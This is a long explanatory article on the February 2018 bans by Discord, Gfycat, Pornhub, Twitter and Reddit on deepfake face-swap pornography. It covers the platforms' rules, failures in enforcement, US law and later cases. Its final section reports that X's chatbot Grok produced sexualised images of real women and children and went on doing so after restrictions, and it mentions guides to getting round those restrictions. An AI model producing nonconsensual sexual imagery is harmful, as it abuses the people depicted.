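# The February 2018 platform bans on deepfake face-swap pornography

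## How face-swap pornography spread and how five platforms responded

In late 2017 a user named "deepfakes" on the discussion site Reddit began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous women, without the women's consent. Within weeks, people were using the name for the videos themselves and for a forum where users made and traded them. Between 26 January and 7 February 2018, five companies said they would not allow the material: the chat service Discord, the clip-hosting site Gfycat, the pornography site Pornhub, Twitter and, last, Reddit.

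Researchers now use the word deepfake broadly. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, define it as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". In the winter of the bans, it meant only a video or image in which machine learning had replaced one person's face with another's. Sexual deepfakes are one kind of nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or faked, made or shared without that person's consent. Some researchers and advocates avoid the word "pornography" because it describes a genre and leaves out the abuse. Sophie Maddocks, who studies the subject at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reissman in *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving* that survivors and experts reject "revenge porn" and prefer "image-based sexual abuse".

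### What the software did

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's moving head and keeps the second person's expressions and pose. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) describes how hobbyists' open-source software did this in 2017 with a pair of neural networks called autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which reduces a picture to a short numerical summary, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that summary. The 2017 design used one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. Because both faces went through the same encoder, its summaries came to record what any two faces can share, such as an expression or the tilt of a head, while each decoder learned one person's looks. To make the swap, the software ran a frame of the performer through the shared encoder and then through the decoder trained on the targeted woman,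 which produced her face with the performer's expression. This required many pictures of her. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, quotes "deepfakes" as working from "hundreds of face images", and the account "deepfakes" gave of his own program fits the same general design.

By then, a Reddit forum, r/CelebFakes, had for years collected still images in which people had used Photoshop to paste celebrities' faces onto porn performers. The BBC's *Deepfakes porn has serious consequences* notes that people have doctored sexual pictures for more than a century. But the work was slow, and a convincing video took roughly the skills and budget of a film studio. Machine learning moved the work from the person to the computer. A short clip could still need more than 40 hours of processing, and the early results had visible flaws. In one of the first videos, a box sometimes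 flickered around the actress's face, and her mouth did not quite match the words. Even so, the artificial intelligence researcher Alex Champandard told Cole that a single programmer with a recent computer could now do what had once required visual effects professionals. The skill these fakes required had protected most people. Now the main requirement was a few hundred photographs, so anyone with that many on social media could be targeted.

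### From one user's posts to a forum of 90,000

The press learned of the videos through a tip. In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a journalist who worked at Vice in 2017 recalls a Twitter message from someone who had seen one of the clips on Reddit. Samantha Cole, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, traced the clip to "deepfakes", who was posting to an appreciative audience on r/CelebFakes. By the time she published her report on 11 December 2017, he had released videos with the faces of five famous women. He would not identify himself but said he was a programmer with an interest in machine learning. When Cole asked him about consent and blackmail, he answered that people can put any technology to bad use and that "it's impossible to stop that". Cole also wrote to the women's managers and publicists to tell them about the videos.

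Accounts differ on when r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum (or "subreddit") for these videos, opened and who opened it. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University and the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, in its entry *Deepfakes*, both give 2 November 2017, and the encyclopedia credits "deepfakes" himself. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), his fans set it up in the weeks after Motherboard found him in December. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues also treat December as its first month in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023), and their archive of its posts begins on 14 December. The archive cannot settle the date because they do not know how many threads had vanished before anyone copied them. If the forum opened in November and was nearly empty until Motherboard's article appeared, that would explain most of the disagreement about the date,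 but not the disagreement about the founder.

At this stage the method still required some programming ability. On 8 January 2018, according to Know Your Meme, a second Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", released FakeApp, a free Windows program that let people without that ability make face swaps. The developer did not disclose how it worked, but Pu and colleagues report a rumour that it used the same shared-encoder design. In an interview with The Register, a technology news site whose report appears in Zeus News' *FYI*, the developer said they wanted to bring face swapping to people without a technical background and conceded that some of them would abuse it. Motherboard had guessed in December that automation was about a year away, but FakeApp came out the next month. The BBC reported that FakeApp had passed 100,000 downloads by early February, although that figure came from the developer and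 does not show how many videos people made with it.

Motherboard published a second report, on FakeApp, on 24 January. The next day, The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) reported that the forum had 15,000 members. Thirteen days later it had about 90,000. Hern (2018), in *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community*, attributes the rapid growth to the app, which must have contributed a good deal, but the app had already been out for more than two weeks when the forum had 15,000 members. The sixfold growth came after the second wave of press coverage, so a large part of the forum's audience probably came from the same articles that alerted the platforms.

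Most of that audience watched rather than posted. Timmerman and colleagues' archive holds posts from only about 1,500 accounts, though it is incomplete and lacks the comments from the last weeks.

The second wave of reporting also brought the first accounts of videos of private individuals. On 26 January, Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) relayed Motherboard's finding that people were using the new app to make videos of women they knew. One person wrote in a chat room that they had collected hundreds of pictures of a classmate from Instagram and Facebook, and another asked a Reddit forum for help with a video of an ex-girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes*. The rules of r/deepfakes forbade using the faces of non-celebrities. This kept some videos off the forum, but members could still make them at home with the software it recommended. Engadget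 also noted that a woman may never find out that someone has made such a video of her.

### Who held what

The makers used several companies' platforms, and each company saw only part of their activity. On Reddit, users discussed the videos, posted requests and shared links, including one to a tool for making the videos. The files were hosted elsewhere, mainly on Gfycat but also on Sendvid and Imgur. Users chatted live on Discord. Some clips on Pornhub drew tens of thousands of views, and at least one Twitter account existed only to publish the videos.

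Reddit eventually banned r/deepfakes, although some members had thought that this arrangement protected the forum because Reddit stored none of the videos and so had nothing to ban. But the arrangement did make each ban less effective. A company could remove only the function it supplied, and members could use a remaining site to organise a replacement.

### Five bans in thirteen days

Discord acted first, on Friday 26 January. Its users had set up a chat area named "deepfakes", with separate channels for general talk, pictures for training the software, and finished videos. About 150 people were logged in earlier that day. The rules required politeness and allowed the faces of celebrities and public figures, but not those of "amateurs" or children. Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos* reported that Discord closed the area shortly after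 the outlet contacted the company. A representative said that nonconsensual pornography "warrants an instant shut down" whenever Discord identifies it. Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord* contrasted this with Reddit, where the much larger forum remained open.

Gfycat began removing the clips without announcing it. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reports that on the evening of 30 January a member of r/deepfakes warned the others that older Gfycat links had gone dead, called it "a targeted purge" and advised them to upload their clips somewhere else. Another member noticed that even failed swaps that looked like nobody in particular had disappeared, and took this as a sign that someone at Gfycat was going through the forum's links. When The Next Web first published *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit*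 (2018) on 31 January, most clips more than a day old were gone, new ones were still appearing, and Gfycat had not yet replied to the outlet. Gfycat then confirmed that it was deliberately removing the clips because it found them objectionable. Users reported that Reddit threads were vanishing too, and Gizmodo concluded that Reddit had joined the purge. However, the BBC reported at about the same time that Reddit had not yet taken direct action, and members may have deleted their own posts.

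Pornhub followed on Tuesday 6 February, telling Motherboard that it regarded deepfakes as nonconsensual and would take them down "as soon as we are made aware". The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reported the statement the next day, along with Twitter's own ban.

The date of Twitter's ban is less certain. BBC's *Deepfake pornographic videos banned by Twitter* places it after Pornhub's announcement, and the radio station Citi 97.3 FM, which reposted the BBC's story under the same title (2018), dated it 7 February. Twitter therefore acted late on 6 February or early on the 7th. The immediate cause is clearer, as Twitter acted after Motherboard asked about a deepfakes account that someone had publicised on Reddit. Twitter suspended the account within hours of the question, which was six hours after the Reddit post according to the BBC.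 It told Motherboard that it would suspend the original posters of such material and any account dedicated to it.

Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn* adds that Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub each announced their position only hours after someone first notified them of the practice. This matches Business Insider's account of Discord but is doubtful for Pornhub, which had already told Mashable that its users were flagging deepfakes and that it was removing them, according to Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*. The press accounts do support the conclusion that journalists had a large influence on when the platforms acted. Discord and Twitter both acted directly after a reporter's message, and the stories about those two bans mention no complaint from any of the women depicted, who had no comparable way to get a same-day answer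 without a newsroom's help. The videos had been circulating openly for weeks, and both companies said their existing rules already prohibited them.

Reporters' questions did not always prompt a platform to act, and Reddit left several unanswered. When Motherboard published its story about Twitter, it had been asking Reddit for comment for 12 days without a reply, so its first request came at about 25 January, just after its report on FakeApp. Business Insider got no response on 26 January, nor did Gizmodo on the 31st. Meanwhile, the forum grew to several times its earlier size. On 7 February, at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, and an administrator posted a revised rule on what the company called "involuntary pornography". A spokesperson emailed Motherboard a statement about a "welcoming, open platform" that gave no reason for the timing. The BBC described Reddit as under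 growing pressure from the other platforms' bans. A Reddit user quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) thought it "quite clear" that the publicity had forced the decision. The order of events makes that easy to believe, although Reddit never said so.

DW dates the closure to Thursday 8 February, which must be a mistake. The closure came at 1 p.m. in New York, when it was still Wednesday evening in Germany, and Bloomberg Law published *Reddit Bans AI-Created 'Deepfakes' Pornography Videos* (2018) two hours later.

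Reports also differ on the forum's size on its last day. Vice put it at "approaching 90,000" subscribers, Naked Security at over 90,000 that morning, and the BBC, with the most exact figure, at more than 91,000. Hern opens with "nearly 100,000-strong" but says a paragraph later that membership was approaching 90,000, so the higher number looks like generous rounding.

Reddit closed several other forums along with r/deepfakes. One was r/CelebFakes, where "deepfakes" had posted his first videos and where Photoshop fakes had circulated for years without the company intervening. Reddit left open a few offshoots that carried no pornography. These included r/FakeApp, where people helped one another with the software, which lasted nine more days.

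## Writing a rule that covers faked sexual images

Companies that banned nonconsensual intimate imagery before 2018 were mostly thinking of real pictures that a former partner had leaked or a hacker had stolen. A face swap shows something that never happened, and the naked body belongs to someone else. Each of the five platforms therefore had to decide whether its existing rule covered the videos or it needed a new one. Gfycat, Discord, Pornhub and Twitter relied on their existing rules and explained in statements to reporters how they interpreted them, while Reddit wrote a new one.

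### Four companies that kept their old rules

Gfycat's terms were the vaguest. Cafolla (2018), in *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting*, noted that they did not directly prohibit fake porn or revenge porn. They contained only a long list of forbidden material, printed by Gizmodo, that began with "unlawful" and ended with "otherwise objectionable". Gfycat said it found the clips objectionable, and under its terms it needed no other reason to remove them. A company with such a clause does not have to redraft it when a new abuse appears. But uploaders cannot tell in advance what will be removed, and a woman who finds herself in a clip has to rely on the staff to find it objectionable.

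Discord closed the "deepfakes" server and permanently banned the users, citing its policy against nonconsensual pornography. The statement that Sophos News reproduces does not mention faked images, so only the decision to close the server showed that Discord considered them covered by the policy.

Pornhub was more explicit. In a statement printed by The Next Web, its spokesperson defined nonconsensual content as "revenge porn, deepfakes or anything published without a person's consent or permission". Taken literally, the last phrase covers any video, sexual or not, of anyone who has not agreed to its publication.

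Twitter allowed pornography as long as users marked it as sensitive, so its rule depended entirely on consent. Users could not post intimate photos or videos of someone "produced or distributed without their consent". The word "produced" helps the rule cover deepfakes, because a ban on distribution alone could be read as covering only real pictures that somebody has leaked. Vice thought that deepfakes fell "solidly within" the policy. People could still argue about whether a face swap is an intimate video *of* the woman whose face it shows, and Twitter did not address this in its statement.

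### What Reddit changed

Reddit's rule dated from 2015, the year after hackers stole celebrities' nude photographs and people posted them on the site. As Motherboard reported at the time, the original version covered any sexual image "posted or linked to on reddit without your permission". By January 2018 the rule, as Gizmodo quoted it, forbade "the posting of" images of a person naked or engaged in a sexual act, "taken or posted without their permission". The 7 February version, which PC Gamer's *Reddit bans 'Deepfakes' subreddit, the home of the fake Witcher porn* quotes most fully, forbade "the dissemination of" such images "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked".

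The word "taken" in the old rule implies a camera. Nobody took a nude picture of the woman whose face was used in a face swap, and the performer whose body it showed had usually agreed to the filming. A member of r/deepfakes could therefore argue that the old rule did not apply, although the word "posted" gave Reddit a basis for applying it if it wanted to. The new rule's "created" removes that argument, and its phrase about faked depictions removes the related argument that the naked person is somebody else. The word "apparently" lets Reddit's staff act on how an image looks without first establishing who agreed to what. "Dissemination" probably covers links as well as uploads, which mattered because the forum's files sat on other companies' servers.

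Another sentence bans posting someone else's pictures to make explicit fakes or to ask for "'lookalike' pornography". This covers ordinary clothed photographs, which the old wording did not. In a lookalike request, someone posts a woman's picture and asks for pornography with a performer who resembles her, a practice that involves no forgery and is much older than deepfakes.

Until that day, a single rule had covered both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors. Reddit split it in two, which allowed a different test for each. For adults, the test is whether the image is sexual and whether the person agreed to it. For minors, consent is irrelevant and nudity is not required. Loveridge (2018), in *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content*, reports that the minors rule extends to anime and, in some cases, to images of fully clothed children.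 According to Naked Security, the moderators of r/deepfakes had announced hours before Reddit closed it that they would remove swaps with minors' faces without warning and report the posters.

Hern noticed that the rewritten rules had dropped a clause banning content that "glorifies or promotes rape or non-consensual sexual violence", which was odd for an update about consent. Reddit said it now enforced this under its broader ban on promoting violence.

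Reddit also told users that it would rely on "first-party reports", meaning reports from the person in the image, and would take context into account, according to The Week, which cited The Verge. One reason to rely on such reports is that a stranger often cannot tell whether the person in a sexual image agreed to it, but this leaves reporting to someone who may never learn that the video exists. That person also had to find the form. Loveridge traced the route through several menus, starting with "Message the Admins" and "Something Else", to a message that only account holders could send. A separate help page required no account, but the menus did not lead to it.

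### Four cases

The table gives a plain reading of what each company had published by 7 February. "Discretion" means the company could remove the item but had not committed to doing so.

| | Celebrity swap labelled as fake | Old Photoshop still | Nonsexual swap | Request with someone's photographs attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gfycat | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion |
| Discord | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
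| Pornhub | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Twitter | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reddit | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

No company made an exception for fakes labelled as fakes, and none limited its rule to fakes made with machine learning. Reddit applied its rule to Photoshopped stills too, closing r/CelebFakes and, as Vice reported, r/YouTubeFakes, which had carried similar stills of well-known YouTubers for years. Naked Security describes the new wording as a clarification of an existing ban. If that is right, both forums had openly broken the rules for years. It seems more likely that Reddit had never read "taken or posted" as covering fakes, and that it could hardly leave the older forums open once its rules explicitly banned fakes.

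The typical nonsexual swap of early 2018 put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in. Reddit's rule applies only to images with nudity or sexual conduct, so the company left up r/SFWdeepfakes, r/videofakes and r/FakeApp. Gfycat seems to have removed some of the Cage clips in its purge, according to The Next Web. Either someone at Gfycat disliked face swaps in general or the staff removed whatever the forum had linked to, and the company's terms permitted removal for either reason.

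Reddit's rule went furthest beyond the others in its treatment of requests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women*, which carries Washington Post reporting from late 2018, describes a man on a deepfake site who attached 491 photographs of a woman, many of them from her Facebook account, and offered to pay for "good work". Members delivered a video two days later. On Twitter, the photographs would have broken no rule on intimate media, because they were not intimate. On Reddit, the man would have broken the rule as soon as he posted them, before any video existed. However, the sentence in Reddit's rule concerns the posting of pictures, so someone who only typed a famous woman's name and asked for a video would not have broken it.

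### The argument over labels and consent

DW quotes a Reddit user who asked, "If they're clearly fake, what's the problem?" The developer of FakeApp also thought the wrong was in the deception, telling Hathaway in *The desperate race to stop fake celebrity porn* that it was "profoundly unethical" to pass the videos off as real. On this view, an honest label solves the problem, and the name r/deepfakes already labeled everything on the forum as fake.

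Labels can be removed, though. The Inquirer found a fake of one actress that someone had captioned as real "leaked" footage and that had drawn more than 1.5 million views on a major pornography site. But objecting only that labels can be lost would concede that a labelled fake is harmless. The sociologist Katherine Cross rejected that view in an interview with Farokhmanesh (2018), in *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*. Cross pointed out that the makers themselves quarrelled about whom they could use. Many of them considered film stars fair game, yet a post asking whether it was all right to make a video of one's crush met strong resistance. Cross argued that if the videos were as unreal as their makers said, nobody would mind making them of people they knew. A video that is real enough to arouse the man watching it is also real enough for the woman in it to object to. One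 of the forum's defenders had already conceded much of this, calling its work "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding to the women".

Cross's argument is more convincing, although deception still matters to the women. The woman in the video made from 491 photographs knew it was fake and still felt "violated". She also worried about whether her family and coworkers would believe it was fake. If people mistake the video for real, that harms her further. A label can prevent only this further harm, and only while it stays attached to the video.

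Another defence, made in a widely shared post that Hern quotes, was that the technology was coming anyway and was safer in everyone's hands than in a few people's. That may be a reason to publish the software and to let people discuss it, which Reddit continued to allow for a time, but it does not seem to justify videos of women who had not agreed to appear in them.

Many users objected less to the rule than to the way Reddit introduced it. Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021), in *Dealing with deepfakes*, analysed 582 comments on Reddit's announcement and found that users thought the changes sudden and poorly reasoned. Users believed enforcement depended more on press coverage or money than on any settled view of harm. The comments show distrust but cannot establish Reddit's motives, because commenters do not know what goes on inside the company. Loveridge reports that commenters named forums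 still open that day, including one for lurid pictures of underage girls playing sports. The 2015 rule had also followed a scandal about famous women, which supports their view. This suggests that Reddit was likely to leave a forum alone if nobody wrote about it, though it does not make the 2018 rule a bad one.

### The other woman in the video

Nearly all of this argument concerned the woman whose face appeared. As Samantha Cole wrote years later in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, every deepfake contains at least two people, and the one whose face the software erased is almost always a porn worker. MIT Technology Review's *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (2026) describes a former performer who ran her new professional headshot through a face-recognition program in 2023. It returned a scene she had filmed about ten years earlier, with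 a stranger's face on her body. She recognised it by the garish background. She told the magazine how terrible it felt to be "part of somebody else's abuse".

Read literally, several of the 2018 rules also protect the performer whose body is used, since she is the naked person in the picture and did not consent to this version of it. Pornhub's phrase "anything published without a person's consent" covers her, as does Twitter's word "distributed". However, the companies' statements did not mention performers, and a system that relies on reports from the person depicted works badly for them. A performer has to find the video, recognise herself without her face and then persuade a moderator that the body is hers. The adult-industry lawyer Corey Silverstein told the magazine that fans sometimes recognise performers by a tattoo or a scar.

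### Why the law did not get there first

In 2018, a woman whose face was used in a deepfake could not count on United States law to protect her. "It falls through the cracks", the law professor Danielle Citron told Wired in a passage reproduced in Stanford CIS's *People Can Put Your Face on Porn*. Privacy law, including the state laws against revenge porn, punishes the exposure of something private and true, and a deepfake exposes nothing true about the woman. A deepfake labelled as fake could also escape defamation law, which punishes false statements of fact, because it arguably makes none.

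Free speech was the larger obstacle. Geoffrey Stone, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, said in Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* that as long as a video does not claim to be real, it counts as salacious entertainment, which the law has long protected. *Face-Swapping Porn* gives the example of a 1983 Hustler parody advertisement that portrayed the televangelist Jerry Falwell recalling drunken sex with his mother. Falwell sued for libel and emotional distress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

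The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private company can ban content that a legislature perhaps cannot. The law did not push companies to ban it, though, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. In a Verge article that survives as Techyes' *Is it legal to swap someone's face into porn without consent?*, the law professor Eric Goldman explained that a woman who won a court order could enforce it against the uploader, if she could find him, but not against the site.

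Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so a site that receives a valid copyright complaint must take the video down or share the uploader's liability. This made copyright the strongest tool available. But in R Street Institute's *Selling AI-generated fake porn is (probably) a good way to get sued*, the think tank's Charles Duan says that the maker of the original pornographic video would have a perfectly good claim, "not on behalf of the victim". The performer rarely owns the film either, according to Goldman.

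The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought existing law was enough. It argued that prosecutors could use extortion and harassment laws, and that women could sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress or for "false light", a claim against publishing something highly offensive that gives a false impression of a person. About two-thirds of the states recognise false light. But EFF also said that in matters of public interest the woman must prove that the maker intended people to believe the video, a condition that weakens EFF's argument. The typical deepfake that winter showed a film star and was labelled as fake, so she could hardly prove this. Private women stood a better chance in principle, but they first had to identify an anonymous man and pay a lawyer to sue him. When the woman in the Inquirer's report looked for the man responsible, his account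 had vanished.

Prosecutors sometimes used laws written for other crimes. In 2016, California charged a man with 11 counts of identity theft, accusing him of putting his former wife into pornographic images. The federal law that now covers such images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, dates from 2025. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who advises the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Rolling Stone in 2018 that private companies might be the best hope until legislators caught up, and gave the example of Google dropping the sites from its results.

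### Later extensions

That September, Google took the smaller step of adding "involuntary synthetic pornographic imagery" to its list of removable material, so that anyone could ask it to block results that falsely showed them "nude or in a sexually explicit situation". Blocking a result makes the video harder to find but doesn't take it down. The wording doesn't help the performer whose body appears in the video, because the footage of her body is real.

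In January 2020, with a presidential election approaching, Reddit added a rule against impersonation. Sophos' *Reddit bans 'impersonation,' but satire and parody are still OK* quotes the rule, which covers "deepfakes or other manipulated content presented to mislead". The rule depends entirely on deception, so a fake speech by a politician breaks it if the poster presents the speech as real, while the Cage clips are still allowed as parody. Reddit also kept its 2018 rule, so labeling a fake can make it acceptable if it is political but not if it is sexual. The company had seen few political deepfakes and told users, as Adweek reported, that it wanted to guard against them in advance, which it had never done with sexual deepfakes.

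Discord's *Non-Consensual Adult Intimate Media Policy Explainer* (2024) put the company's 2018 interpretation in writing, naming deepfakes among the sexual images that users may not create or share without the consent of the person shown. Reddit has since exempted AI-generated sexual images of fictional people from its own rule, in an update that htxt reported.

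## Finding and removing the videos after the bans

A platform can enforce a ban in two ways. With report-based removal, it takes a video down only after someone reports it. With proactive detection, it searches for banned material itself, either as people upload files or among the files it already stores.

Report-based removal requires little more from the platform than a form and some staff. The woman in the video does most of the work, because she has to find and report it, then start over if someone uploads it again.

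Proactive detection shifts that work to the platform, which must pay to examine every file, including the great majority that break no rule. The platform can easily search titles for a word or match copies of videos that moderators have already removed, but recognising a new fake is much harder. Software that attempts it will sometimes flag a lawful video, so people have to check the results.

In February 2018 Pornhub relied mainly on reports, while Gfycat adapted software to detect the fakes. Both left well-known deepfakes online for months.

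### Pornhub and the word "deepfake"

Pornhub promised to remove deepfakes once "made aware" of them, but it set no deadline and did not commit to looking for them. Two weeks later a spokesperson told Hathaway, writing for the Daily Dot, that the site did not use AI to block the videos. It relied on "keyword blocking", flags from users and moderators, and a removal form. Hathaway wrote that the announcement and the flags had "apparently been enough to discourage uploaders".

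In April, Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed News searched for "deepfake" on Pornhub's home page and found more than 70 of the videos. The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) quotes this finding and reports that Pornhub had blocked results for "deepfakes" but not for "deepfake" or "deep fakes", which partly explains the result. The site also seemed to suggest other variants of the term to people who searched.

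Hathaway may have been right that the ban put some uploaders off, but the article gave no figures, and nobody counted the videos before and after the ban. The blocked search term could easily have misled an observer, since anyone who searched for the forum's name, "deepfakes", would have seen an empty page while the videos were still up. Blocking a search term also makes a video harder to find for the woman who wants to report it. Warzel's count of 70 videos is a minimum, because the search could find only videos that their uploaders had labelled. By labelling them, the uploaders had more or less made Pornhub aware of them already.

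### Gfycat's detector

Gfycat already had two programs it could adapt. It had built Project Angora to improve picture quality by searching the web for a sharper version of a clip, and Project Maru to recognise celebrities so that the site could tag them.

Suppose someone uploaded a clip that put a film star's face on a porn performer's body. Maru would match the face, perhaps imperfectly, with the star, and Angora would search the web for the original footage. If Angora found the same body in the same room with a different woman's face, the clip was probably a swap. A human reviewer then decided whether it was, and Gfycat used that decision to train the software further.

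This works much better for celebrities than for private people. Maru can recognise a face only if it has reference pictures, and there are thousands of a film star online but few of a student. Angora works without identifying the woman, so in principle it could expose a swap of anyone. But the original footage has to be online, and something has to mark the clip as suspicious first. Both programs would probably have missed a video of a classmate made from obscure footage.

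The swaps of early 2018 should still have been easy to catch. Most showed celebrities, most used professional porn, and Hathaway noted that some carried a FakeApp watermark. But Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* reported that early deepfakes of three famous women were still at their original Gfycat addresses. The check dates from about the middle of 2018, because the reporter described the effort as "half a year in". Gfycat asked for the links and removed those videos. The reporter then uploaded a new file of one of them without difficulty, and it was still up several hours later.

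Gfycat said that people had uploaded the videos before its detector existed, and that it relied on user reports to find older clips. The site held more than 40 million of these older clips. A spokesperson said that scanning them all would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and that Gfycat was still a startup. If that means $200,000 to $1 million, scanning would cost between 0.5 and 2.5 cents per clip.

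That may have been a lot of money for Gfycat, but the company did not need to scan everything. Deepfakes appeared in late 2017 and the detector arrived in February 2018, so only a few months of uploads could have contained deepfakes. If those months made up a tenth of the library, a made-up but not unreasonable share, scanning them would have cost between $20,000 and $100,000. The company could have started with the clips that r/deepfakes had linked to.

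The new file should have gone through the detector like any other, and Gfycat had just removed the same video, so cost does not explain the re-upload. A platform can keep a perceptual hash, a short code computed from how a picture or video looks, for everything it removes. The code changes little when someone compresses or resizes the file, so software can compare each new upload with everything moderators have already rejected. Large platforms had used such codes against images of child abuse for years.

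Videos stayed online in 2018 because the companies had not looked through old files, blocked re-uploads of removed ones or accounted for the singular form of the banned word. The videos Motherboard found had been at the same addresses since before the ban, and many on Pornhub had the banned word or something close to it in their titles. Vice attributed Gfycat's trouble to the "cat-and-mouse nature" of moderation, in which users find a way round each new filter, and a maker of nonsexual swaps had predicted "something of a stalemate" to Hathaway. That may describe a later stage of the problem, but it doesn't fit what happened in 2018. FakeApp's developer even told Hathaway that the program would never try to evade detection. Gfycat acted when a reporter got in touch, as had happened with the Twitter account in February.

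### Pornhub stops judging videos one by one

On 4 December 2020, the New York Times published a column about videos of child abuse on Pornhub. Four days later, Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading. Mastercard and Visa stopped processing its payments on 10 December. On 14 December, Pornhub took down everything that unverified users had posted, which was most of its library.

Pornhub could decide whether a video stayed by looking up its uploader instead of examining the video, which avoided the expense that had deterred Gfycat. But this also removed a great many lawful videos posted by people who had filmed themselves willingly.

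Verification identified the uploader but did not show whether anyone else in the video had agreed to be there. In 2024 Pornhub began to require proof of identity and consent for everyone who appears. A face swap should fail this test, because its maker does not have the film star's consent and the performer whose body is shown agreed only to a different film. The rule means that moderators no longer have to decide whether a video is fake or rely on the woman shown to notice it, but it works only if someone compares the documents with the faces.

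The pressure on Pornhub came from payment companies and from reporting and lawsuits about child abuse, and had little to do with deepfakes. It has continued. In September 2025 the site's owner, Aylo, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of "doing little to block" child abuse material. Law360's *Pornhub To Pay $120M To End Child Abuse Content Cases* reports a further settlement in August 2026, which also commits the companies behind the site to change their policies extensively.

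In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn argued that the FTC's settlement could wreck prosecutions of people who share child abuse images. American courts generally treat a scan that a company chooses to run as a private search, so the constitutional limits on police searches don't apply. If the government orders the scan, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the state and needed a warrant. A US law that ordered platforms to search for criminal deepfakes would create the same problem.

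### X, Taylor Swift and Grok

In January 2024, users of X, formerly Twitter, spread sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that were made entirely by an image generator rather than by face swapping. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days, but searches with the name in quotation marks still worked. Pornhub had used the same keyword method, with a similar gap. X's rules already banned the images, and Swift's fans reported them in large numbers, but the company acted too slowly.

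X has a built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. From May 2025, some users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. By the end of December, the practice had become a craze. A 24-hour count in early January 2026 found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this number from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

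In 2018 Twitter could learn of a deepfake only after somebody uploaded it. Grok received the photograph and the request before any new image existed, so xAI could have made it refuse. Instead, on 9 January 2026, the company limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that users on X could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters found that Grok would still produce sexualised images when told that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Understaffing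 may partly explain this. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse, and to remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

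The case has moved slowly and narrowed. In February Ofcom decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, so the investigation covers Grok's activity on X. On 14 October, after X had changed its age checks, Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

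The European Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The legal question is whether Grok counts as part of X's service or as a related system, and Vergnolle argues that it must be one or the other. The duty to assess risks would achieve very little if a platform could leave out its own chatbot.

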